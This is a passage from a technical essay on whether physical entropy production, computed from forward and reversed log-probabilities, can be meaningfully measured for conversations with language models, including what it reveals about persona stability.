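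σ = log P(x₁, …, x_N) − log P(x_N, …, x₁).

Suppose a user asks for a recipe, the model suggests a curry, and the user then asks for a version without coconut. In the reversed conversation, the request to leave out the coconut comes before anyone has mentioned the curry, though each reply may still follow its own question. Any coherent conversation contains references to earlier turns, so σ will usually be large whether or not the conversation has drifted.

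Reversing the order of the messages would be worse, because every answer would come before its question. If the role labels kept their original sequence, the user's words would also appear as the assistant's and vice versa. That swap alone would change the probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found in five chat models that the average Shannon entropy was lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

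To calculate the full σ, a researcher has to know the probabilities of both participants' words. In self-play with open models, both are available. With a human participant, nobody knows how probable the user's messages were, let alone how probable they would have been in reverse order. This rules out the entropy production of the whole conversation. What remains computable is the model's share,

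σ_A = Σ [log p(aₜ | earlier text) − log p(aₜ | earlier text in the reversed conversation)],

where the earlier text includes the message uₜ in both cases. This treats the user's messages as an outside influence. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) treats outside influences on societies in a similar way, by replaying them in reverse order along with the states.

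If the messages come from a fixed script, the backward probabilities of the replies sum to 1 and the integral theorem holds for σ_A. It generally fails if the user reacts to the replies. For example, in a two-turn conversation, the user might say thanks after a warm first reply and complain after a cold one. In the reversed conversation, the model reads the thanks or the complaint before it writes the reply that originally came first. If it then writes a warm reply with probability 0.9 after thanks and a cold one with probability 0.9 after a complaint, the average of e^(−σ_A) is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 instead of 1, and the average of σ_A could even be negative. Physicists face the same problem when a controller reacts to a system, and they correct for it with a term for the information the controller has gained.

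Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because Sagawa's calculation relies on the visible text completely determining the model's next probabilities. If a model first writes a private chain of reasoning, the probability of its visible reply is a sum over every chain it might have written, which two scoring passes can't compute. Compaction also needs a backward counterpart, since the software would summarise different text at that point in the reversed conversation. The easiest case to measure is therefore self-play between open models with no hidden reasoning, in conversations short enough to fit in the context window.

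### Labels instead of full text

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by calculating σ for labels, such as topics, instead of the full text. As with net flows, grouping texts under labels can hide a direction but can't create one, if the researcher groups the backward process the same way.

Two labels reveal especially little about direction, because in any stationary sequence of two labels, such as "in persona" and "out of persona", every pair and every triple of labels occurs as often as its reverse. *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* (2023) warns that, with such coarse coding, detecting a direction requires sequences of at least four symbols. A single numerical score is not much better. Sagawa's calculations for linear processes with normally distributed noise show that the entropy production of one score levels off as the sequence gets longer, whereas that of two scores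 can keep growing.

The closest existing work on question answering covers only one exchange. Halperin (2025), in *Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures*, treats a language model as a Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information to control a physical system. He represents a source document, a question and an answer as distributions over topics. One transition matrix turns the document's distribution into the question's, and another turns it into the answer's. He chooses the two matrices that diverge least from each other and defines faithfulness as 1/(1 + D), where D is that smallest divergence. He uses part of the same procedure to calculate "semantic entropy production", which tends to be low when faithfulness is high. He tested both measures on ten examples from Nvidia's annual report.

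Because the matrices are inferred from the three distributions, they need not describe how the model produced its answer. The smallest divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_a from p_q, since a matrix with every row equal to p_a and another with every row equal to p_q satisfy the constraints, and no other pair gives a smaller divergence. Once the topics are fixed, the faithfulness score therefore doesn't depend on the document. If the answer and the question have the same mix of topics, any matrix that produces that mix gives D = 0 when used for both, so the data don't determine the transitions. There is also no sequence of turns to reverse.

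### What the number can be used for

Entropy production can be a useful statistic for comparing two conditions if the researcher changes one thing, such as the system prompt, and keeps the scoring model, the kind of reversal, the length and the user's script the same. A higher σ in one condition would then mean that the order of turns matters more to the model's predictions in that condition. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* uses a forward–backward contrast only as a statistic for detecting unfamiliar situations, and explicitly doesn't claim to estimate physical entropy production.

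Taguchi's method could provide a zero baseline for a single conversation. Ten turns have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a researcher would have to sample them and include the reverse of each sampled order. A control script whose turns don't refer to one another would show how much of σ comes from ordinary references, such as the one to the coconut.

Interpreting σ as effort, heat or the energy needed to maintain a persona is not justified. Living cells use energy to stay out of equilibrium, and local detailed balance relates that energy to entropy production, but a conversation has no such relation. σ also doesn't track how stable a persona is. Suppose one persona lapses with probability 0.01 per turn and another with probability 0.4, and each returns with probability 0.5 per turn. Both are two-state Markov chains, so both have zero entropy production once they reach a steady state,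 although the first persona is intact about 98% of the time and the second only 56%. σ can also be large in a conversation about a recipe even if the persona never lapses.
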